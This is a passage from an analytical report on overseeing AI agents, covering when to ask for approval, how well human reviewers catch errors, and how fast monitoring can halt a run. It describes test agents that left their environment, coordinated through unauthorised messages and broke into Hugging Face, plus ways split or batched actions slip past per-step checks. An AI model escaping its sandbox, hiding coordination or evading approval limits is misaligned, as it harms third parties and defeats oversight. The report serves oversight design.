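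The harness also has to carry out the exact action the recruiter approved. European payment rules set a similar requirement for online payments. Under the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one voids the authentication code. Similarly, a harness can store the exact call the recruiter approved and refuse to run a different one in its place. This prevents the action from changing after she approves it, but she may still approve a mistaken action.

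### When an action is worth a question

A question is worth asking if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, only the errors that the reviewer misses go through, so the expected loss is p × L × (1 − d), plus c. Asking therefore saves p × L × d − c, and the agent should ask when

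p × L × d > c

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice of €10,000. There is a 1% chance that the account number is wrong, in which case the company couldn't get the money back. An employee needs ten minutes to check it, which costs €5 at €30 an hour, and she catches 60% of such errors. Asking her to approve the payment then saves 0.01 × €10,000 × 0.6 = €60 on average, for €5. If she catches only 5% of errors, it saves €5 on average, the same as it costs.

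Companies tend to choose approval points based on L, but the reviewer's skill matters just as much. Asking an employee to approve a €10,000 payment is pointless if she has nothing to compare with the account number the agent found. Showing her the number from last year's invoice might help more than adding another approver. The rule also leaves out the cost of blocking correct payments. If she blocks 2% of them and each delay costs €100, each question costs about €2 more on average.

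*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) derives a similar rule for a robot that has failed at a task and can either attempt a repair or ask a person first. With the paper's illustrative costs, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, it should act, because asking has an expected cost of 4.8 and acting 3.0. The accuracy at which the robot should stop asking falls from 82% to 24% as the cost of a question rises from 1 to 6, and at a cost of 10 it should never ask. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold will therefore ask too often when its reviewer is busy and too rarely when the reviewer is free.

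Developers often use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says an agent should go to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. This is much easier to program because nobody has to estimate L or d. However, any one condition is enough, so the agent will interrupt people about harmless actions that it is unsure about.

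Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, give more specific triggers. They built a small AI model that reviews each action an agent proposes and either lets it run, asks a person or refuses it. It should ask in five situations:

- The action lacks an important detail, such as the amount of a payment.
- Authority for the action is unclear, for instance because the user says that someone else approved it.
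- The action is irreversible and has a large effect.
- The target is ambiguous, as when two applicants have the same name.
- The action depends on something that nobody has checked, such as whether a position is still open.

Four of these are signs that p may be high, and the other, the irreversible action, has a high L. This distinction affects what the agent should ask. If two applicants are called Anna Schmidt, the recruiter needs to choose between them, and an "approve" box would be useless.

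Chen, Hu and Wang think the system should automatically refuse some actions, such as sending confidential data to an outsider or destroying audit records, without asking a person to approve them. Refusing an action that is almost certainly wrong does little harm, whereas a tired reviewer might approve it.

### When several agents share one person

The cost of asking also depends on how many other agents are waiting. If a recruiter spends ten minutes on one agent's request while three other agents wait for her, and each agent's delay costs €10 an hour, the wait adds €5, raising the cost of the question from €5 to €10.

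*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation for questions about missing information. Each agent can search for the information, ask the person or continue with other parts of its task. The paper proves that a policy that considers each task separately cannot be optimal, because each answer delays the other tasks. Its proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules.

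Approvals differ from these questions in two ways. The person answering questions in the model is always correct, so d is effectively 1. An agent can also sometimes find missing information by itself, but it can't approve its own letter. The finding that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early probably applies to approvals too. The recruitment agent could submit a doubtful CV as soon as it finds one and continue with the rest while the request waits.

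### How often to check work that can be undone

If an agent extracts a qualification incorrectly, the error does no harm until somebody acts on it. The main loss is the work that builds on the error, so a person can check at intervals instead of approving each step.

Suppose errors arise at a rate of λ per minute, the person checks every T minutes, and each check takes c minutes. Checking then costs c/T per minute of work. An error is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average half the interval, T/2 minutes of work, comes after it and is wasted. Multiplied by the rate of errors, this is a waste of λT/2 per minute. The total cost per minute is

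c/T + λT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λ/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λ)

If a check takes 2 minutes and the agent makes one error every 100 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 2/0.01) = 20 minutes. Checks and wasted work then take up 12 minutes per hour. The total rises to 25.5 minutes with checks every 5 minutes, and to 20 with hourly checks. But it is only 15 with checks every 10 or 40 minutes, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. The best interval grows slowly as agents improve, because the error rate has to fall to a quarter before the interval doubles.

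This calculation values a minute of the person's time the same as a minute of the agent's. If the person's time is worth ten times as much, c rises from 2 to 20 and the best interval is about 63 minutes. The calculation also assumes that every check finds the error. If c is 2 and a check finds the error only 60% of the time, the best interval falls to about 13 minutes, because an error that one check misses also spoils the work done before the next. This figure assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of finding the error at each check, but a reviewer who has missed an error once may well miss it again.

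The formula counts only wasted time, so it doesn't work for irreversible actions. If the agent sends a letter every two seconds, all 360 rejections go out within 12 minutes, and a check after 20 minutes comes too late to stop any of them. Even with a check every minute, 30 letters would go out between checks. A person has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them, so the company should use the rule for single actions to decide which ones need approval.

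### A test of intermediate checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate checks with people. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each, such as booking a hotel. In almost all trials, people checked the final result, went back through the steps to find the first error and told the agent how to fix it. The agent then redid the work from that point. The researchers call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

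Their model estimates how long each stage takes and how likely the agent is to get each step right, then places checks to minimize the expected total time. The trade-off is the same as in the square-root formula, but the model can put more checks where errors are likely. In a simulated 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it places only one check, at the end.

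In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants saved about 29% of their time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. With the model's checks, they spent more time confirming results in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to look at.

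The study probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, but at the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none. On those runs, extra checks only add time. The model also treats everything before a successful check as correct, but participants in the first study failed to find an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

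Time spent was the only downside in the model, and none of the simulated actions could hurt anyone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

The recruiter can still use the result about early errors by checking the agent's work after the first 20 CVs. The agent needs up to three hours for all 400, so it finishes these within about nine minutes. If it has misunderstood what counts as a forklift licence, she can find out before it processes the other 380. An error in a single CV affects hardly any later work, and she is unlikely to find it at an interval check.

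### Harmless steps, split actions and late questions

A sequence of actions can do harm even if a careful reviewer would approve each one. For this reason, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concludes that judging steps in isolation is not enough. *TRACE* (2026) describes three ways this harm can happen in long runs. Someone may split a malicious goal into ordinary-looking tool calls, hide instructions that take effect much later, or gradually corrupt the agent's context.

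Approving actions one at a time can also let through harm that no one intended. Suppose the recruitment agent proposes to drop applicants who have a gap of more than a year in their CV, then those who have only worked part-time, then those who can't start within two weeks. A recruiter might accept each filter as reasonable, but together they could remove most of the applicants who have been looking after small children.

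*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI agents that do scientific research. The checker judges each proposed tool call together with all the earlier ones. It found 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that a monitor looking at one call at a time had missed. However, an AI model judged what counted as dangerous, and a company would also want to know how many harmless runs the checker stops. A human reviewer needs the history as well. For example, a request to apply the third filter could show that the filters have removed 140 people so far, including four fifths of those with a career break.

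Limits on single actions have a similar weakness. Suppose the agent must ask before it rejects more than 50 applicants at once. It could reject all 360 in eight batches of 45 without asking, perhaps only because the database tool works best with small batches. European payment rules address this with a running total. A customer may make remote payments of up to €30 without strong authentication, but only until those payments total more than €100 or number more than five in a row. For the recruitment agent, the harness could count all rejections for a job, including those by sub-agents, and reset the count only when a person approves.

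Sometimes the agent asks for approval too late. If the company's careers website shows applicants their status as soon as it changes in the database, they will read "rejected" while the recruiter is still deciding whether to approve the letter. The agent has to ask before it takes the first step that people outside the company can see.

Approval can also come too early, because the situation may change before the agent acts. In their survey of computer-use agents, Chen and colleagues note that even a short delay can cause this failure. For example, the recruiter signs the list on Friday, an applicant sends in a missing certificate on Saturday, and the agent rejects him on Monday. The harness could prevent this by comparing each applicant's file with the version the recruiter saw and holding the rejection letter if anything has changed.

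### Agents that misjudge the risk

The p in the rule is the actual chance of an error, which can differ greatly from the agent's own estimate. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs €500, the recruiter catches 60% of errors when asked, and a question costs €5. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, asking saves €15 on average, which is more than the question costs. But if the agent estimates its error rate at 0.1%, it expects to save only €0.30 and doesn't ask. A company should therefore estimate p from the agent's measured errors on similar cases.

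In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang gave each model a proposed action and its history and had it choose whether to run the action, ask about it or refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 chose to run 14.75% of the actions it should have asked about, and it asked about 13.52% of the actions that were fine. For GPT-5.5, these error rates were 27.46% and 8.33%. The researchers' own much smaller model got both down to about 5%.

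It has an advantage partly because the researchers trained it on their own labelling rules, while the other models only had instructions. On an email service that it hadn't seen in training, it failed to ask in 7.69% of the cases where it should have, and asked in 16.49% of the cases where it didn't need to. Its accuracy there was 85%, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A company can make this model more or less cautious without retraining it by changing how much more likely "run" must be than "ask" before the action goes ahead. The setting that best balanced the two kinds of error was 78% for a password manager and 38% for a ticketing system. But no setting removes every error. If a reviewer model missed 5% of 360 rejection letters, 18 people would get a letter that nobody had approved. A fixed approval point in the harness is safer for irreversible actions, and a model can check the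 rest for problems.

### Approval points for the recruitment agent

The company must estimate L to decide where to place the approval points. Suppose one interview in ten leads to a job, and the job is worth €5,000 more to the applicant than the alternative. A wrongful rejection then costs the applicant €500 on average, so L is €500. If reading a CV takes ten minutes of the recruiter's time, worth €5, and catches 60% of errors, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrongful rejection is above 1 in 60.

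Suppose the agent finds no forklift licence for 50 of the 400 applicants and ranks the other 350. The recruiter could then divide her time like this:

| Point in the chain | What the recruiter does | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 20 CVs | Compares the extracts with the CVs | 40 minutes | The work is reversible, but a misunderstanding would repeat |
| No licence found (50 people) | Looks for the licence in each CV | 1 hour 40 minutes | A single missed line decides the outcome |
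| Ranks 41–70 (30 people) | Reads each CV | 5 hours | A small scoring error could have cost them an interview |
| Ranks 71–350 (280 people) | Reads 15 random CVs and decides on the batch | 2 hours 30 minutes | Individual errors are unlikely, but a shared fault could affect many people |
| Status changes and letters | Nothing, if they match the signed list | None | The harness can compare them with the list |

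This takes just under ten hours, compared with 60 hours to read all 360 CVs before rejection. She makes all her decisions before the agent changes anyone's status. She doesn't read the CVs of the 40 people on the invitation list, because an interviewer can still notice if one of them is unsuitable.

The batch decision needs the most justification. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some fault, such as trouble with an unusual CV layout, has led the agent to wrongly reject one in ten of the 280 people. Each person then has a 0.5% chance of having been wrongly rejected, and reading that person's CV would save an average of €1.50 for €5 of the recruiter's time. But the same fault would cause all of these errors. If it exists, it has cost 28 people €500 each, or €14,000 in total. A random sample of 15 CVs would then include at least one of those people 79% of the time. If the recruiter recognises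 the fault when she sees it, the sample saves an average of 0.05 × 14,000 × 0.79, or about €550, for €75 of her time.

The recruiter's approval should cover 280 named people, one letter and one version of the ranking. The payment rules are similar, since authentication for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees. A question published by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, raised the concern that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. But a harness can easily compare long lists, and the recruiter doesn't have to read every name for her approval to be tied to them. The approval should lapse if the agent adds someone to the list, but it can remain valid if the agent removes someone, because nobody then gets a letter that she hasn't approved.

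A person who approves 280 rejections with one signature has not decided each case individually, so on the broad reading of SCHUFA the company would still need a legal basis for automated decisions about these people.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Most of the €500 is the applicant's loss. If the company counted only its own loss, say €50 for missing a good candidate, it would find the two-minute licence checks worthwhile, but not reviewing the 30 CVs near the cut-off or the random sample.

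## How well people review what agents do

The calculations for approval points assumed that the recruiter catches 60% of the errors she looks at. In four experiments published in 2026, people who reviewed the work of AI agents caught between 14% and 60% of the errors. The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of people, so an average would mean little. Companies have plenty of data on how often users approve what an agent proposes, but these data are much weaker evidence of whether users notice mistakes.

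### Misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, such as good and bad actions. A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is approving a bad action, and a false alarm is stopping a good one.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are bad. The reviewer catches 80% of the bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. She stops 80 of the 100 bad actions and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 80 of her 575 stops, about one in seven, are right. Although she is fairly good at the job, colleagues who have to deal with the false alarms may well ask her to be less strict.

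If she becomes less strict, she will also miss more. The theory assumes that each action looks more or less suspicious to her, that bad actions look more suspicious on average, and that she stops everything above some threshold. Her ability is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average good action and the average bad one on this scale of suspicion. If good and bad actions form two bell curves of the same width, then

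d′ = z(share of bad actions caught) − z(share of good actions stopped)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it. In this example, d′ is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.5. It would be zero for somebody who couldn't tell good actions from bad ones. The table shows what the same reviewer would achieve with three different thresholds.

| Share of good actions she stops | Bad actions caught (of 100) | Good actions stopped (of 9,900) | Share of stops that are right |
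|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

When errors are rare, even an alert reviewer has a reason to move her threshold towards the one in the bottom row. Suppose she considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If half of the actions were bad, she would make the fewest mistakes by catching 89% of the bad ones and stopping 11% of the good ones. With the same ability but only 1% of actions bad, she makes the fewest mistakes at the threshold in the bottom row, which lets 73 of the 100 bad actions through.

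For most oversight, though, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the recruitment example, a wrongful rejection costs €500, while stopping a correct rejection to read the CV again costs €5 of the recruiter's time. At that ratio, she should be about as suspicious as if half of the rejections were wrong, even though only 1% are. But a recruiter who thinks mainly of her own workload will approve too many rejections.

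### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Like the override rate in Singapore's guidance, the approval rate isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose again that 1% of the proposed actions are bad. One user catches 80% of the bad actions and wrongly stops about 2% of the good ones. Another refuses every 33rd prompt without reading any. Both approve about 97% of prompts, but out of 10,000 actions the first user lets through 20 bad ones and the second about 97.

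The approval rate sets an upper limit on how many bad actions users catch, because users who refuse 3 prompts in 100 can't have stopped more than 3 bad actions in those 100. If 10% of the agent's proposals were bad, users would be missing at least 70% of them. But a company can't calculate that share without knowing how often the agent proposes bad actions, and it can't learn that from the approvals.

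Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan may be easier to judge than a command. But a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, and such a rejection doesn't show that she would notice an error.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had chosen to approve all actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. These reports only cover things that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval ends well.

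More experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions by users rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or has to stop.

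Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

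An interruption rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because nobody knows how many interruptions there should have been. Users' reasons for interrupting make the rate a little easier to interpret. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue on their own. Of these three reasons, only the first has much to do with catching errors.

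People also seem less involved where the work is harder to check. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls and found that the model sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved.

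### How many errors people catch

Measuring how many errors people catch requires knowing where the errors are, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, they saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

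Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already seen at least 50 prompts refused it about 5% of the time. At a 5% refusal rate, checking the €10,000 invoice in the previous section would only just pay for itself. The decline may be due to fatigue, or it may arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts, in which case those who reached 50 may have been careless from the start.

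The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer. The figure is therefore better evidence that people can miss an obvious danger than of how often they do at work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better result from people who don't work in the software industry. The 34 participants in one group each approved or refused an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day of email, errands and travel. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and only about 6% of the actions that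 the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

This catch rate depends on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't mentioned a call, but many people might welcome one. Excluding the call, participants blocked 68% of the overreach.

The other two experiments used errors that people had to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect, and the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate would have been quite different with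 other defects.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 employees of a large technology company answers from Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype from the section on plans. The questions required several steps of web research, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could read the agent's record of its steps and use the web themselves. Judging by the published averages, they spotted 26 of 48 wrong answers, or 54%.

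The catch rate was lowest in the experiment where the bad action was rarest. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, while at least a third of the cases in the other experiments contained some kind of error. Signal detection theory predicts that people miss more errors when errors are rarer, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. An agent that a company is willing to use would presumably make errors in far fewer than a third of its actions, so the three higher catch rates probably overstate how well reviewers would do at work.

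The tasks were also short. The 17 developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of them from the same company, gave their agents fairly small jobs too, which made the results easier to review. None of this research shows how well a person would review the recruitment agent's 2,000 actions.

### Why active reviewers miss errors

Participants in the programming experiment missed many hidden defects even though they usually did some checking. They went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases with a defect, but checked something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40. In 35 of those, the checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means, such as reading the code.

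The largest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't reveal this. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Similarly, the recruiter could carefully check every forklift licence the agent found and never discover the ones it overlooked.

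Some participants in the study of web research approved wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. This form of automation bias is particularly relevant to long chains of actions, since a sensible sequence can contain one bad step. In an earlier part of the same study, 12 people used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but they didn't get the right answer either.

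Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. In 79% of the cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that their solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yan's participants also reported having a high degree of control in every group, including the one that blocked the least overreach. A company therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by asking how confident they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked may be a little more useful, because participants in the programming experiment tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect.

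Research on older kinds of automation suggests that the problem could get worse over time. According to Dissanayake and colleagues' summary, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. Later research found that people monitor a reliable system less closely. This evidence comes from other settings, so we can't use it to predict how fast a recruiter would lose her skill at reading CVs if an agent read most of them.

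The programming experiment suggests that programming skill matters. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in recruitment, an employer should choose reviewers who are good at judging applicants rather than those most used to working with the agent.

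### What improves review

The most common advice is to ask people less often. Signal detection theory supports this if the harness can remove requests that are almost certainly fine. Suppose it removes from review 9,000 of the 9,900 good actions in the earlier example and none of the bad ones. The same reviewer would then stop 125 actions, 80 of which (64%) would be bad, so she would have much less reason to become more lenient. But she can't catch any bad actions that the harness removes from review.

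The experimental evidence on setting rules in advance is less encouraging. Yan had a second group of 35 people set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but after statistical adjustment the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group.

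Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra people for only the second group after the initial random assignment. In a third group, an AI model cut the number of prompts to 10 by letting harmless actions through, and people blocked 54% of the overreach, no better than with 18 prompts. But few people would get tired after 18 prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who would otherwise face hundreds. Fewer prompts would save them time, but nobody has shown that they would catch more errors in the remaining ones.

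Better displays seem likely to help when people can't tell what they are approving. In 31 of the 290 reports about files, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that an approval screen restate what the user wanted, show the combined effect of the agent's actions, and present claims that the user can check.

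Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. However, the published averages imply that they spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

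The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This may be partly because the display put a green check mark next to every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. With only 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but a checklist based on the agent's own account is risky.

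The evidence for planting test errors is more promising, though indirect. In the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made him suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the experiment had no comparison group that went without feedback.

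The effect of a warning may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because the second group had only six people. If warnings do wear off this quickly, one planted error at the start of the day would do little, and a company would have to spread several through the work.

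A company can also plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch, which approval rates don't show. The employer could add ten invented CVs, each mentioning a forklift licence in the middle of a paragraph, to the 50 in which the agent found no licence. At two minutes each, they would take the recruiter 20 minutes to check. If she finds six of the ten licences, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If she finds 60 of 100 over ten batches, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The invented CVs have to be about as hard to check as the real ones, and the harness must remove them before anybody sends letters.

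Reviewers also need enough time, but time alone doesn't ensure that they catch errors. Participants in the programming experiment spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the difference is the time it took to fix the code. In the study of web research, people spent almost four minutes on each answer and still missed nearly half of the wrong ones.

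Activity is a poor guide to how well reviewers use their time. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. An employer that judged reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could reward the less effective ones.

Reviewers might also catch more errors if they formed a view before seeing the agent's answer, an arrangement that Sterz and colleagues mention. Dissanayake and colleagues mention earlier research on such "cognitive forcing functions", but it was about AI advice, not agents that act. The recruiter could try this with the 50 CVs in which the agent found no forklift licence. The employer could mix in some CVs in which the agent did find one, so that she wouldn't know its answer before opening each CV. With the agent's answers hidden, she would record whether each applicant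 has a licence. She would still spend two minutes on each CV, and the harness could then show her only the cases where she and the agent disagree.

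## Watching a running agent, escalating and stopping it

When an agent must wait for approval, a slow recruiter only delays it. Without that wait, the agent keeps acting while she decides. Oversight then depends on five steps: the run produces signals, such as log entries; a person or an automated reviewer reads them; the reviewer flags anything suspicious; someone with the authority to intervene decides what to do; and the agent halts.

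Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, suggests live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs and a way to halt the agent, but an organisation with all four can still stop the agent too late.

### Delay and the time to harm

The sequence prevents serious harm only if

time to read + time to alert + time to respond + time to halt < time to serious harm

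where both sides start at the first sign of trouble. Take the earlier case in which the agent sends 360 rejection letters, one every two seconds, with no approval point. Because of a fault, many of them go to the wrong applicants. A monitoring program compares the letters with the ranking once a minute.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The program reads the log and finds the mismatch | 1 minute |
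| The alert reaches the recruiter's phone | 1 minute |
| She sees it and opens the dashboard | 8 minutes |
| She works out what is wrong and presses "stop" | 4 minutes |
| The agent and its sub-agents halt | 1 minute |

This adds up to 15 minutes, but the agent finishes in 12, so every letter goes out. A program that read the log every 30 seconds would hardly help, because the recruiter accounts for 12 of the 15 minutes. Letting the program pause the agent as soon as it found the mismatch would help much more. The agent would then halt within two minutes, after at most 60 letters, and the recruiter could investigate while it waited. If the alert were false, the employer would lose about a quarter of an hour.

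The employer can also lengthen the time before harm occurs. If the agent sends one letter every 30 seconds, the batch takes three hours and only 30 letters go out before the recruiter stops it. If the mail system holds each letter for half an hour, she can stop them all.

Average response times can be misleading. Suppose the recruiter sees nine out of ten alerts within 8 minutes but is away for an hour when the tenth arrives. Her average is about 13 minutes, well within the half-hour hold, yet she misses the deadline one time in ten. If the monitoring program also detects only 80% of faults, she stops the letters in time for 72% of them.

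### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Agents in the tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for solutions to their tasks. They were in the company's live systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

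OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe in unusual detail what the overseers saw.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't grasp the significance of the messages |
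| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An outage, and then an administrator account that nobody had authorised | Took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
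| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

On 27 June the first three steps worked, but the response failed. The monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff identified the test it came from and found that the agents were communicating through a shared service. Probing a network may have looked normal in a hacking test, which would make it hard to tell when the agents had gone beyond the test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that reached Hugging Face used a different weakness in later runs. But it would have given OpenAI an earlier reason to look at its other tests.

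On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests too late to protect secrets in OpenAI's cloud. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes later, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The default for these alerts is now to pause, whereas on 27 June staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. If both limits had applied on 19 July, staff would have decided to pause by 13:03, leaving 100 minutes to stop the agents before they read the secrets.

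An agent can still take many actions in an hour. Fortune (2026) reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 to 180 an hour, most of which failed. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

Some of OpenAI's monitors weren't running on these tests. The company already used AI models to read the reasoning of many of its agents, and it estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acts, so a monitor has to check the model's actions too.

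*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. But the investigation was about the agents' behaviour, so the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

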